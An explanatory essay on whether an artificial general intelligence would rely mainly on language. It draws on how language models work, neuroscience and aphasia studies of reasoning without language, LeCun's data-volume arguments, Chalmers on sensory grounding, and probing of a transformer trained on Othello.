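# Language and general intelligence: whether an AGI would think mainly in words, and how systems with parallel reasoning and world models might be built

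## What it means to rely on language

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the intellectual work people can do in nearly all domains. The strongest AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers (its parameters). Developers train it first to predict the next piece of text, then usually on tasks such as following instructions or solving mathematical problems. Such systems do much of their reasoning by writing. A more complex general intelligence might still depend mainly on generating language, or it might use language for only a small part of its work. The question is open, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "depend", "mainly" and "language".

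Researchers also mean different things by AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the definitions by whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility of a well-educated adult. The AI researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, means a system that can do nearly any cognitive task that people can, but Goldfeder and colleagues object that "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking.

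That last objection bears directly on language. If AGI only has to do desk work, a system that reads and writes already has much of what it needs. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel says a true AGI should also be able to repair cars, untie knots and prepare food. It is far less obvious that words would be enough for those tasks.

### How a language model produces text

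Before a language model processes a sentence, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. The program tends to split words in other languages into smaller pieces. For example, in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German sentence of twelve words.

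The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, partly by using information from earlier tokens. These vectors are called hidden states. After the last layer, the network uses the last token's hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

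A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *u*ᵢ, its probability is

exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 per cent. The program draws one token at random according to these odds, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Everything a chatbot writes comes out of this loop.

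Real models are much larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bigger of its two versions has 61 layers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each layer works on 7,168 numbers per token. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens.

Because each new token goes back in as input, a model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. If asked how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8, the model can write "32", then "16", and have both numbers in its input when it writes "48". The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. DeepSeek's model has one mode that answers immediately and two that first write out reasoning between opening and closing markers. In the mode that reasons most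 extensively, DeepSeek adds an instruction to write out the entire deliberation, including rejected hypotheses.

The network keeps some of its internal numbers in memory between passes to save work, but it can recompute them from the tokens alone. When a machine breaks down halfway through an answer, DeepSeek's engineers rebuild the lost numbers by running the saved tokens through the network again. The text still may not state everything the network computed along the way. Some designers also let a network take several reasoning steps in its hidden states before it writes anything, which is called latent reasoning.

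### Tokens that are not words

The tokens in this loop don't have to be language. To the network, a token is an entry on a list, and training alone determines what the entry stands for. Jurafsky and Martin describe speech recognisers that take in tokens representing sound and output tokens representing text. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, also classifies images. To classify an image, the program cuts it into small square patches and feeds them in where the words would go.

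Movement can also be represented as tokens. Engineers can divide the range of a robot's elbow, say 180 degrees, into 256 steps and give each step its own token, so that token 140 means "elbow at about 98 degrees". A model generates that token by the same procedure a language model uses to generate the next word, but the token represents a joint position, not a word. Text, images, sound, touch and movement are modalities, meaning kinds of input or output, and one vocabulary can include tokens for several of them.

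Even a chatbot's vocabulary includes tokens that people would never say. *DeepSeek-V4* lists special tokens that work as commands. Engineers add one after a user's question to have the model judge whether a web search is needed, and another after a conversation to have it write a title. The model calls outside software by writing a tagged block with named parameters, which is text but not ordinary prose.

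Computer code and formal proofs are harder to classify. They have a vocabulary and a grammar, and people read and write them. But a compiler or proof checker determines what each line means, while the meaning of an English sentence depends on how people use English. Most of the dispute about language and intelligence concerns languages like English and Chinese, so it is safer to explicitly count formal notations separately.

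### Three roles, and three ways of measuring them

A system can learn from language, reason in it, or act through it. A cook may learn a dish from a book, think about it without words, and make it with a knife. Artificial systems can also use language for some of these things and not others.

Even a language model doesn't learn entirely from language. DeepSeek's training data include code and mathematics as well as web pages and long documents. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern model into four stages, and in the last one the developers set problems with a clear right answer and reward the model for reaching it. The model still writes text in that stage, but it learns from whether it succeeds at the task rather than from text someone else wrote.

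"Mostly" also needs a careful definition. One could measure the share of a system's computation that goes into language. In DeepSeek's larger model, turning a hidden state into scores for the vocabulary takes roughly 7,168 × 128,000 multiplications, or about 0.9 billion. The model uses 49 billion parameters on each token, so this step is about 2 per cent of the computation, leaving aside the cost of looking back over earlier text. The rest of the arithmetic takes place in hidden states, where there are no words. But training shaped nearly all of that arithmetic to predict text, so one could also put the share near 100 per cent. The measure is therefore close to useless until researchers can establish what the hidden states represent.

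The share of a system's output that is language is much easier to measure, since anyone can sort the tokens by kind and count them. But that share is weak evidence of how much the system relies on language, because a program could print a running commentary on its decisions that had no effect on them.

The most informative measure of reliance on language is whether language is necessary, which can be tested by removing it and seeing what fails. This is difficult because language has to be removed from one role at a time. For the first role, Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks that learned from language with networks that learned only from nonlinguistic data, on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. They predict that the second group would manage the kinds of intelligence found in other animals but struggle with analogies, with working out what others are thinking, and with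 the wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

Switching off a model's chain of thought, as DeepSeek's quick mode does, doesn't settle whether its reasoning relies on language. The model still learned from trillions of tokens of text, so its successes don't show whether it could have managed without them. Its failures are ambiguous because a model that skips the written steps also runs fewer forward passes, and it may do worse from lack of computation rather than lack of words.

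### Four cases

A chatbot uses language in all three roles. It learned largely from text, it may reason in text, and it answers in text. The necessity test is trivial for the channel, because a chatbot communicates in language by definition. Whether it needs language to learn or to reason is a hard question.

A chess engine doesn't rely on language to play. It stores the position as data, generates the legal moves, looks ahead through the possible replies, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move with the best prospects. Some engines learn how to score positions by playing against themselves. The engine may print "Nf3" for its user, but it could equally send two coordinates to a mechanical arm. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever. So a machine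 can surpass every human at a demanding intellectual task without language. But the engine can only play chess, so its success doesn't show whether *general* ability needs language.

The third case is a model that writes machine-checked proofs. DeepSeek tested its model on theorems stated in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. In one set-up, the model worked directly with the Lean compiler and a search tool, and could make up to 500 tool calls per problem. In another, which used more compute, it first wrote candidate solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, checked and filtered them itself, and passed the remaining ones to a proving agent as guidance. In both, a strict verifier decided whether to accept the final proof. DeepSeek says it included the prose stage because informal reasoning explores better, while the checker guarantees correctness.

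Here natural language is a medium and formal notation is the channel. The finished proof may contain no English even though its main idea came from pages of English reasoning, and anyone who looked only at the final output would miss this. Comparing the two set-ups doesn't settle whether the prose was necessary, because the first also ran at the highest reasoning effort, so the model wrote out its thoughts in both.

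The measures disagree most for a robot whose movements are generated as tokens. Suppose engineers start from a language model and train it further on recordings of people steering a robot arm. The model receives a camera image and the words "put the cup in the sink", and it emits a stream of motor tokens. None of its output is language, and its reasoning may not involve language either, unless the engineers have it write a short plan first. Yet its ability to cope with a kitchen it has never seen may depend on what it learned from text about cups and sinks. Engineers could test this by training the same network on the robot recordings alone and comparing the two models in unfamiliar kitchens.

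### Who holds what

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in November 2025 to found the company AMI Labs. In an April 2026 lecture, he treated language models as essentially a dead end for human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He instead proposed world models, which predict how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. He also maintains that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

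LeCun rejects the term AGI as well. In a talk given while still at Meta, which Language Log transcribed under the title *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that human intelligence is quite specialised, which makes "general" a misnomer. LeCun also co-wrote a paper with Goldfeder and Wyder that proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything they can do and can also learn useful tasks beyond their range. It would be measured by how fast it learns. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That may well be true, but it is an objection to the word "general"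 more than to the idea of a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

Lupyan and colleagues argue that language may be key both to more general AI and to central parts of human intelligence, and that learning without it would leave something important out. This could be true even if LeCun is right that models built on text are not enough, since a system might need language and also a great deal that text cannot supply. Lupyan and colleagues also say explicitly that language can influence thinking and perceiving without being the medium of thought. Their case is mainly about what a mind learns from, and an AGI could confirm this while doing most of its thinking in some form other than words.

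## Whether human thought depends on language

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so if their reasoning depended on language, that would be a reason to expect an AGI to need language too. Many people say they think in words. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that human reasoning doesn't depend on language. They think people use language mainly to communicate thoughts produced outside the brain's language areas.

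### Two abilities that come apart

Their argument depends on knowing where in the brain language happens. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. Researchers scan a person reading sentences and then lists of made-up words, and mark the areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas, which neuroscientists call the language network, usually lie in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They respond to speech, writing and signing, whether a person is understanding language or producing it, and they are sensitive to both word meanings and sentence structure. If people think with words or grammar, this network should be active while they think.

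Human thought mostly does not depend on language. Fedorenko and colleagues review brain scans of people doing arithmetic, reading computer code, holding things in working memory and working out what someone else believes. The brain's language network is largely inactive during these tasks. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can hardly understand or produce a sentence, yet they can solve algebra problems, reason about causes, find their way around and recognize when another person holds a false belief.

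Language can also survive when reasoning is impaired. Some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but keep a full command of language. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite schizophrenia and genetic conditions such as Down and Williams syndromes, but they allow for subtle language deficits in the genetic conditions, so the brain-damage cases are cleaner evidence. Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when each of two abilities can survive the loss of the other. This is stronger evidence that the abilities are separate than a one-way pattern would be. If patients only ever lost language and kept their reasoning, language might just be the more fragile of two abilities that share the same machinery.

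Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that the form of languages suits communication. Common words tend to be short, and words that belong together in meaning tend to be close together, which makes sentences easier to process. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between directly related words add up to 13. In two word orders that real languages rarely use, the total would be 20 or 22. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long taken ambiguity as a sign that language is not primarily for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that thoughts don't seem ambiguous, while speakers can safely reuse short words because listeners fill in the rest from context.

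This part of the argument is weaker. A tool that evolved for one purpose can later serve another, as Fedorenko and colleagues point out. A language well suited to communication might therefore still be useful for thinking, so the argument rests mainly on the dissociations.

### Logic in the scanner

Formal logic is the kind of thinking one would most expect to need language, because logical arguments and sentences both combine small parts into larger structures according to rules. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested whether it does with 29 adults from the Boston area. They first mapped each person's language network, then gave subsets of the group three kinds of puzzle in a brain scanner.

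In the induction task, participants had to discover a rule from examples. A participant who saw [5, 7] turn into [7, 5, 7] had to work out what [8, 6, 3] would become. The answer is [3, 6, 8, 6, 3], because the rule puts a mirror image in front of the list. After eight problems, a diagram showed the rule, and the participant applied it to two more lists. By comparing the two phases, the researchers could separate finding a rule from using one.

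The deduction task used syllogisms, in which a conclusion either follows from two premises or doesn't. Suppose that if a block is large, it is not yellow. When told that the block is large, most people see at once that it isn't yellow (*modus ponens*). It takes more effort to see that if the block is yellow, it isn't large (*modus tollens*). Half the problems replaced the key words with nonsense such as "tep" and "ag".

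In the third task, matrix reasoning, participants saw four geometric images and had to pick the one that didn't fit. The hard version required them to infer an abstract rule, while in the easy version three images might show the same simple shape and the fourth a different one.

| Task | People scanned | Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) | Did the multiple demand network respond? |
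|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 29 | Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 | Not part of this comparison |
| Induction | 17 | Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | Yes |
| Syllogisms | 23 | Hard against easy deductions | −0.04 | No |
| Matrix reasoning | 17 | Hard against easy patterns | 0.15 | Yes |

Of the three logic tasks, only induction, in which people searched for rules, produced a statistically reliable response in the language network. That response was about a sixth the size of the response to reading sentences and no larger than the response to reading made-up words.

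The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Kean and colleagues located it in each person with a test of spatial memory. It was more active when people were finding rules or solving hard matrices, but not when they faced harder syllogisms. Harder syllogisms activated other frontal and parietal areas, and the group's preprint *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a frontal network distinct from both the multiple demand and the language networks. Induction and deduction therefore appear to use different regions, both outside the language network.

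The language network responded strongly to both the easy and the hard syllogisms, about as much as to ordinary sentences, which is unsurprising because people had to read them. Its response didn't change when the deduction got harder, even though people became slower and less accurate. Subtracting the response to easy problems from the response to hard ones removes the effect of reading, but it would also remove any contribution that language made equally to both.

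### Two men who lost language

To find out whether reasoning needs an intact language system, Kean and colleagues tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50). Both had extensive damage to left frontal and temporal areas. They scored at or near chance on tests of grammar, and had marked difficulty telling who did the splashing in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

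On paper versions of the induction task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in July 2026 that the men could also convey the rules with gestures or sketches. On a standard matrix test, in which people choose the missing image from five options, S.A. solved 25 of 30 problems and G.S. solved 26. Those scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, better than about 95 per cent of people.

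The sample is only two patients, but people with such profound aphasia are rare, and milder cases would be weaker evidence because those patients might reason with their remaining language. A more serious gap is that neither man took the syllogism test, because it requires reading. The matrix test mixes deduction with induction, so the evidence on pure deduction comes only from the scans. Kean and colleagues call for nonverbal tests of pure deduction.

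They also say their research doesn't address the role of language in acquiring logical concepts or in learning to reason as a child. Both men lost their language in their forties, so it could have contributed to their reasoning for decades before then.

### The case for a larger role

Lupyan and colleagues accept that the brain processes language in specialised areas, but deny that this makes the rest of thinking independent of language. Grammar and the sounds of speech may become separate in the brain with practice, while what a person learned through language continues to shape how they see, sort and reason. They compare this with a language model that diagnoses patients. Its circuits for making verbs agree with nouns are probably quite different from its mechanisms for diagnosis, but that doesn't mean it could diagnose patients without language.

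Evidence that thought depends on language includes people with aphasia who reason badly. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared stroke patients with and without the condition. They asked a group of 60 to arrange pictures into a story and to spot what was missing from a drawing, which takes less reasoning. Patients with aphasia scored 35 per cent on the story task, against 61 per cent for the others. This difference held up after adjustment for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the damaged area, but the gap on the missing-part task, 49 against 69 per cent, did not. In a group of 81, patients had to sort cards by a rule that the examiner kept changing without warning. Those with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of 6 sorts, against 4.4 for the others, and patients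 with the poorest comprehension did worst.

The contrast between the two picture tasks is less clear than the significance tests suggest. The raw gaps are 26 and 20 points, and more of the patients with aphasia scored in the clinically impaired range on the missing-part task (19 per cent) than on the story task (14 per cent). The patients with aphasia also had far larger areas of damage, averaging 136 cubic centimetres against 32.

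Kean and colleagues reply that language areas sit close to areas that serve other kinds of thought, so a stroke can damage both. Patients will therefore often lose language and reasoning together, even if neither depends on the other. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage, but that doesn't account for its location. This reply seems right. One person who reasons normally without language is enough to show that adult reasoning doesn't require it, however many patients have lost both. But such a case doesn't rule out that language helps, because the patient might solve a puzzle by a method that healthy people could use but usually don't.

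Interference experiments test whether language helps with other tasks. Researchers keep a healthy person's language busy, for example by having them repeat words, and see which tasks they do worse. Lupyan (2009) found that volunteers under verbal interference got worse at grouping things by a single perceptual feature, such as the redness of cherries and bricks, but could still group things that belong together in a situation. A visual-spatial distraction didn't produce this pattern, and patients with aphasia show a similar one.

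Kean and colleagues reply that researchers can show a task draws on language only if a nonverbal distraction that is as hard as the verbal one disrupts the task reliably less, and is shown to disrupt some other task. Lupyan's visual-spatial control meets part of that standard. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* includes an example of why the rest matters. One team reported that verbal but not nonverbal interference stopped adults from tracking other people's false beliefs, but when another team matched the distractions better for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive.

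Kean and colleagues also object that repeating syllables mostly occupies brain areas that control and perceive speech, not those that handle words and grammar. This objection applies to much of the literature, since repeating syllables or words, known as articulatory suppression, is the most common form of verbal interference. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* describes many versions of the task, which makes results hard to compare. The interference evidence is suggestive at best, but unlike the patient studies, it comes from healthy people thinking in the moment.

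### Learning to think, with and without words

The better argument for language concerns how people learn to think. Lupyan and colleagues note that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people believe. Yet adults who lose language through a stroke show no pronounced deficit in understanding beliefs. People mostly learn what others are thinking by being told, so a natural explanation is that children need language to develop this understanding but can later use it without language.

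Baldo and colleagues describe an extreme case, a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe to profound hearing loss into a family that had no sign language. She first encountered language at 32, when she received hearing aids, and then learned many words but very little grammar. She scored in the average to high average range at spotting missing parts and copying patterns with blocks, but consistently in the impaired range at arranging pictures into stories. On a matrix test, she solved every item that required only completing a visual pattern, but just a fifth of those that required reasoning about relations.

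Chelsea's scores contrast with those of S.A. and G.S., who did very well on the same general kind of puzzle despite having almost no working grammar. The two men may have done better because they had grown up with language, but Chelsea had also never been to school. Her parents scored normally despite leaving school after the sixth and ninth grades, so a short education doesn't explain her results, though a complete lack of schooling might.

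Fedorenko and colleagues read the evidence on language deprivation differently. They agree that it harms many aspects of cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, as expected when children miss a major source of information. But people deprived of language as children can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of cause and effect. They also cite scans in which young children's language areas are already separate from the areas that support reasoning. These scans are weaker evidence than they seem, because the studies found language-selective areas by the age of four, when most children have been learning language for years.

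People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live among people who count, according to Lupyan and colleagues. Very few people could invent such words, but almost any child can learn them. Lupyan and colleagues think a vocabulary contains thousands of abstractions like this, which earlier speakers discovered and new speakers learn with little effort. On this view, much of what looks like individual brainpower was passed down through language.

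Fedorenko and colleagues respond that "nine" is useful because it compresses nine objects into one symbol, and that the numeral "9" does this equally well without involving the language network. But someone had to invent the numeral too, and children usually learn what it means from people who talk to them. The response therefore shows that a person can reason with an abstraction without using words, but not that the person could have acquired it without them.

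The two camps are closer on this than their titles suggest. Fedorenko and colleagues say humanity would probably not have been as successful without the culture that language allowed it to accumulate. Kean and colleagues grant that language can help people learn abstract relations, and that writing down or saying intermediate results can reduce mental effort. They add that learning a concept through words doesn't mean one thinks with the language system, just as learning one by looking doesn't mean one thinks with the visual system. Lupyan and colleagues could accept that, since they don't claim that thought takes place in words. The camps still disagree about how much words change the concepts people form, and the brain scans of adults provide little evidence on that question.

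*Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* (Watumull, 2024) defends a much stronger claim from within Chomsky's tradition, that language creates thoughts. Watumull argues that the dissociations test only how people use language, not their underlying knowledge of it. A person who can't read may still know a language perfectly well, and the same might be true of an aphasic patient. But Watumull uses "language" to mean an abstract system that builds structures out of words, musical notes or numbers. S.A. and G.S. may well have been using language in that sense when they solved their puzzles, but then his claim isn't about English or any other language that people speak.

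### From brains to machines

Findings like these invite an inference about AI:

1. Adult human brains carry out language and reasoning in separate systems.
2. The organisation of the brain shows what general intelligence requires.
3. So an AGI would need reasoning machinery separate from its language machinery.

The claim about adult brains has good support for mathematics, code, reasoning about other minds and the kinds of logic that Kean and colleagues tested. For formal reasoning, brain scans and patient studies together provide strong evidence. But the tasks tested are mostly short and have definite answers. Other reasoning, such as working out what an ambiguous contract commits someone to, may depend much more on the wording. Kean and colleagues also want to see tests of reasoning in context.

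The inference from brains to general intelligence fails, or at least nobody has yet justified it. Brains might separate language from reasoning because any capable system has to, or because of how humans happened to evolve. Kean and colleagues leave this open and suggest testing it in artificial neural networks. In an interview with Dolan (2026) in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, Kean says more directly that the human arrangement need not be the only one that can support complex thought, and that artificial systems may reach similar abilities with very different internal representations.

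One decent reason to think the separation is more than an accident is that everyday language is vague and ambiguous, while logic needs exact terms. Kean and colleagues cite studies in which language models did much better at formal problems after converting them into logical notation and passing them to a separate theorem solver. But the studies of model weaknesses they cite in that passage date from 2023 to 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. A model can also benefit from exact notation without a separate reasoner. In DeepSeek's proof-writing system, the language model writes the proofs and a separate program only checks them.

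Several features of human thought also have no obvious counterpart in a language model. Infants solve problems before they can speak, and crows and elephants solve them without ever speaking, so evolution probably added language to an animal that could already think. AI developers instead started with text and got reasoning from it. Brains also keep memory and computation close together, which Kean and colleagues suggest may help explain why different kinds of reasoning occupy different areas. A computer, by contrast, can run very different calculations on the same hardware.

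Human brains use different areas for finding rules and for judging syllogisms, and others for reasoning about people and about physical objects. If an AGI had to have the same divisions as the brain, it would also need separate machinery for each of these tasks, and very few people would accept that without further evidence.

Even if the conclusion were true, the "separate machinery" could be a reasoning module that engineers build and connect to a language model, or specialised parts that a single network develops during training. Han and colleagues' (2026) work on specialised neurons in language models is relevant to the second possibility. The brain evidence isn't enough to choose between these designs. A child's brain isn't assembled from finished modules, and if Lupyan and colleagues are right, part of its separation comes from practice.

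Adults can reason formally without using their language network, which is enough to support a more modest conclusion, that words aren't the only possible medium of reasoning for a general intelligence. An AGI that thought mostly in some other form would therefore not be strange. But the cases of S.A. and G.S. can't show that such a system could learn to think without language, because both had language for more than forty years before they lost it.

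## What models trained on text learn besides language

S.A. and G.S. had spent decades seeing and handling things before they lost language. A language model trained only on text has a great deal of language but no experience of what it describes. If predicting text can still teach a network about the world, an AGI could learn mostly from language, whatever form its thinking took. LeCun thinks text can't teach a system nearly enough about the world for that.

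### A child's eyes and the internet

LeCun's best-known argument compares amounts of data. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for his lecture at Brown, puts a typical training set at 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each:

3 × 10¹³ × 3 = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun counts two million fibres in the optic nerves, each carrying about one byte a second, so the child's eyes have delivered

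16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about 28 per cent more data than the model gets, and a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's text. The figure for text is realistic, since DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would come to about 10¹⁴ bytes. LeCun gave the same calculation in an interview described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) and concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

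In an earlier version of his argument, reproduced in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), LeCun estimated that a child had seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. That ratio has since shrunk about 40-fold, mostly because he cut his estimate for each nerve fibre from ten bytes a second to one. Training sets also tripled, and he now counts three bytes per token instead of two. His conclusion stayed the same, so it can't depend much on the ratio.

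Other estimates suggest that a child takes in far less data than a language model's training text contains. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) estimates that the senses together take in 474 kilobits a second, which over 16,000 hours would be only about 4 per cent of LeCun's figure for text. The post calls its own sums "pretty pie in the sky", and LeCun's are not much more reliable.

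An obvious objection to LeCun is that most of what a child sees is repetition, such as the view of a bedroom wall, an example given by a commenter in the forum thread *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*. The commenter also notes that most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve, but LeCun's figure already allows for that because he counts only what the nerve carries. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun accepts that video is redundant. He replies, in the version that Le copied, that self-supervised learning needs exactly this redundancy. A system that learns this way predicts one part of its data from another, which it can't do if the parts have nothing in common. Self-supervised learning does need redundancy, but web text is full of repetition too.

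Text is also condensed. "Ice is slippery" takes 15 bytes and sums up a great many falls, while a video of one fall might take millions. But a walker can't learn from a sentence how much grip a particular shoe has on a particular patch of ice. Bytes measure storage, and two sources of the same size can differ greatly in what a model can learn from them.

People who are blind from birth receive none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and can still become highly intelligent adults, so general intelligence doesn't require that much visual data. They do have hearing, touch and a body, so their case doesn't show that text would be enough.

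A better argument for LeCun's side is that people need little language. Frank (2023) estimates that a child who hears little speech has heard about 6 million words by the age of five, yet can learn the rules of a new board game at school. A literate 20-year-old has heard or read perhaps 400 million words. LeCun's training set contains 20 trillion, 50,000 times as many. Frank also reports that models trained on human amounts of language produced incoherent text at best. People must be getting something from elsewhere. The senses are an obvious possible source, but evolution and deliberate teaching may also contribute. Learning from text therefore looks inefficient, though it can still work if there is enough text.

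LeCun's own recent research fits this weaker claim. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared text networks with DINOv2, a network that learns from images. For each of about a thousand pictures with matching texts, they listed the ten other pictures that DINOv2 treated as most similar. They did the same for the texts with a text network, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. A language model with 72 billion parameters reached 15 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent by chance, so it had learned from text some of the ways that things resemble each other visually.

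A text network of only 109 million parameters reached 18 per cent. It had learned to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene, instead of predicting the next token. When both methods used the same texts, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many samples to reach the same agreement. However, the smaller network had indirect help from vision. Its texts were captions of web images, a program generated many of them from the images, and the training grouped together captions of the same image.

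### Whether thinking needs senses

Philosophers have an older version of this dispute. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything. He held that they need a sensory connection to the world, so that the symbol "red", for example, has to be tied to seeing red. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds the same idea in many criticisms of language models, including an essay that LeCun wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. He sums it up as an argument:

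1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers thinks the first premise, that language models lack senses, may be false because text input might count as a sense. But he mainly disputes the second, that thinking requires sensing. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental imagery. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why all thinking involves sensing.

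He considers several reasons to believe that thought requires senses. Some psychologists hold that every concept is partly made of sensory material, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Some philosophers hold that thoughts get their content from the thinker's surroundings. That works for "water", but a being without senses could apparently still think that two plus two is four.

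A pure thinker, one with no senses, couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or understand how to ride a bicycle. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama as a particular person, because nothing would connect it to him. Language could supply that connection. People who have never met Obama can think about him after reading the news, because the name has a causal history that leads back to him. Chalmers argues that a system with only text input could do so in the same way. It still couldn't fully grasp colour, but it could know how colours relate to one another and use the words correctly, as a colour-blind physicist might.

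Chalmers doubts that training on text alone would hurt a model's performance much. OpenAI's GPT-4 came in a text-only version and one that also processed images, and the two got similar scores on standardised exams. GPT-4 is long out of date, though, and one would not expect processing images to help on a law exam. Chalmers also cites research by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained on text about colours arranged the colours in nearly the same way as models that had images. He argues that if a text contained all the information in a set of images, a powerful enough model should do equally well with either.

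Chalmers's argument refutes the claim that thinking is impossible without senses. It mostly doesn't affect LeCun's data argument, because Chalmers doesn't say that existing text contains everything the senses provide. Both could be right, since a mind might need no senses in principle even if human writing leaves out much of what a robot would have to know about a wet floor. For building an AGI, what text leaves out matters more than whether a mind needs senses in principle, and it is an empirical question.

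Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, offers a third view, that the meaning of a model's output lies in how people interpret it and hold one another to account. On this view, neither a body nor a world model would give a machine's output meaning. But Fenoglio doesn't take a position on which designs will work, so this view has little bearing on what a system trained on text can do.

### A board inside the network

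Testing whether a network has learned about something beyond its text is easier when that thing is small enough to check completely. One example is Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games, which list only the moves. The network was never shown the board or told the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, which depend on where all the discs are.

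Li and colleagues tested whether the network kept track of the discs by training a probe, a small separate program that reads a fact from hidden states, the numbers inside the network. The probe used the hidden states from partway through a game to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Its predictions were highly accurate, but only when the probe was non-linear, which meant it could perform fairly complicated calculations itself. A linear probe, which just multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, did poorly.

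Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than the disc's colour, so the label for a black disc changes with every move. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was highly accurate by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such a probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer.

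A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the hidden states to see whether the network's predictions changed. Millière and Buckner describe the simplest version in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). The experimenter picks an empty square and adds numbers to the hidden state that shift that square towards "mine". The transcript stays the same, but the network now predicts the moves that would be legal if the extra disc were there. So the network uses its record of the board to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes this as a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves.

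Benjamin Spiegel argues in The Gradient that the Othello result proves little about physical understanding. Two people can play a full game of Othello by writing symbols on paper, whereas sweeping a floor requires physical action. The list of moves also determines the state of the whole board, but there is no reason to think that a description in words determines the complete state of the physical world.

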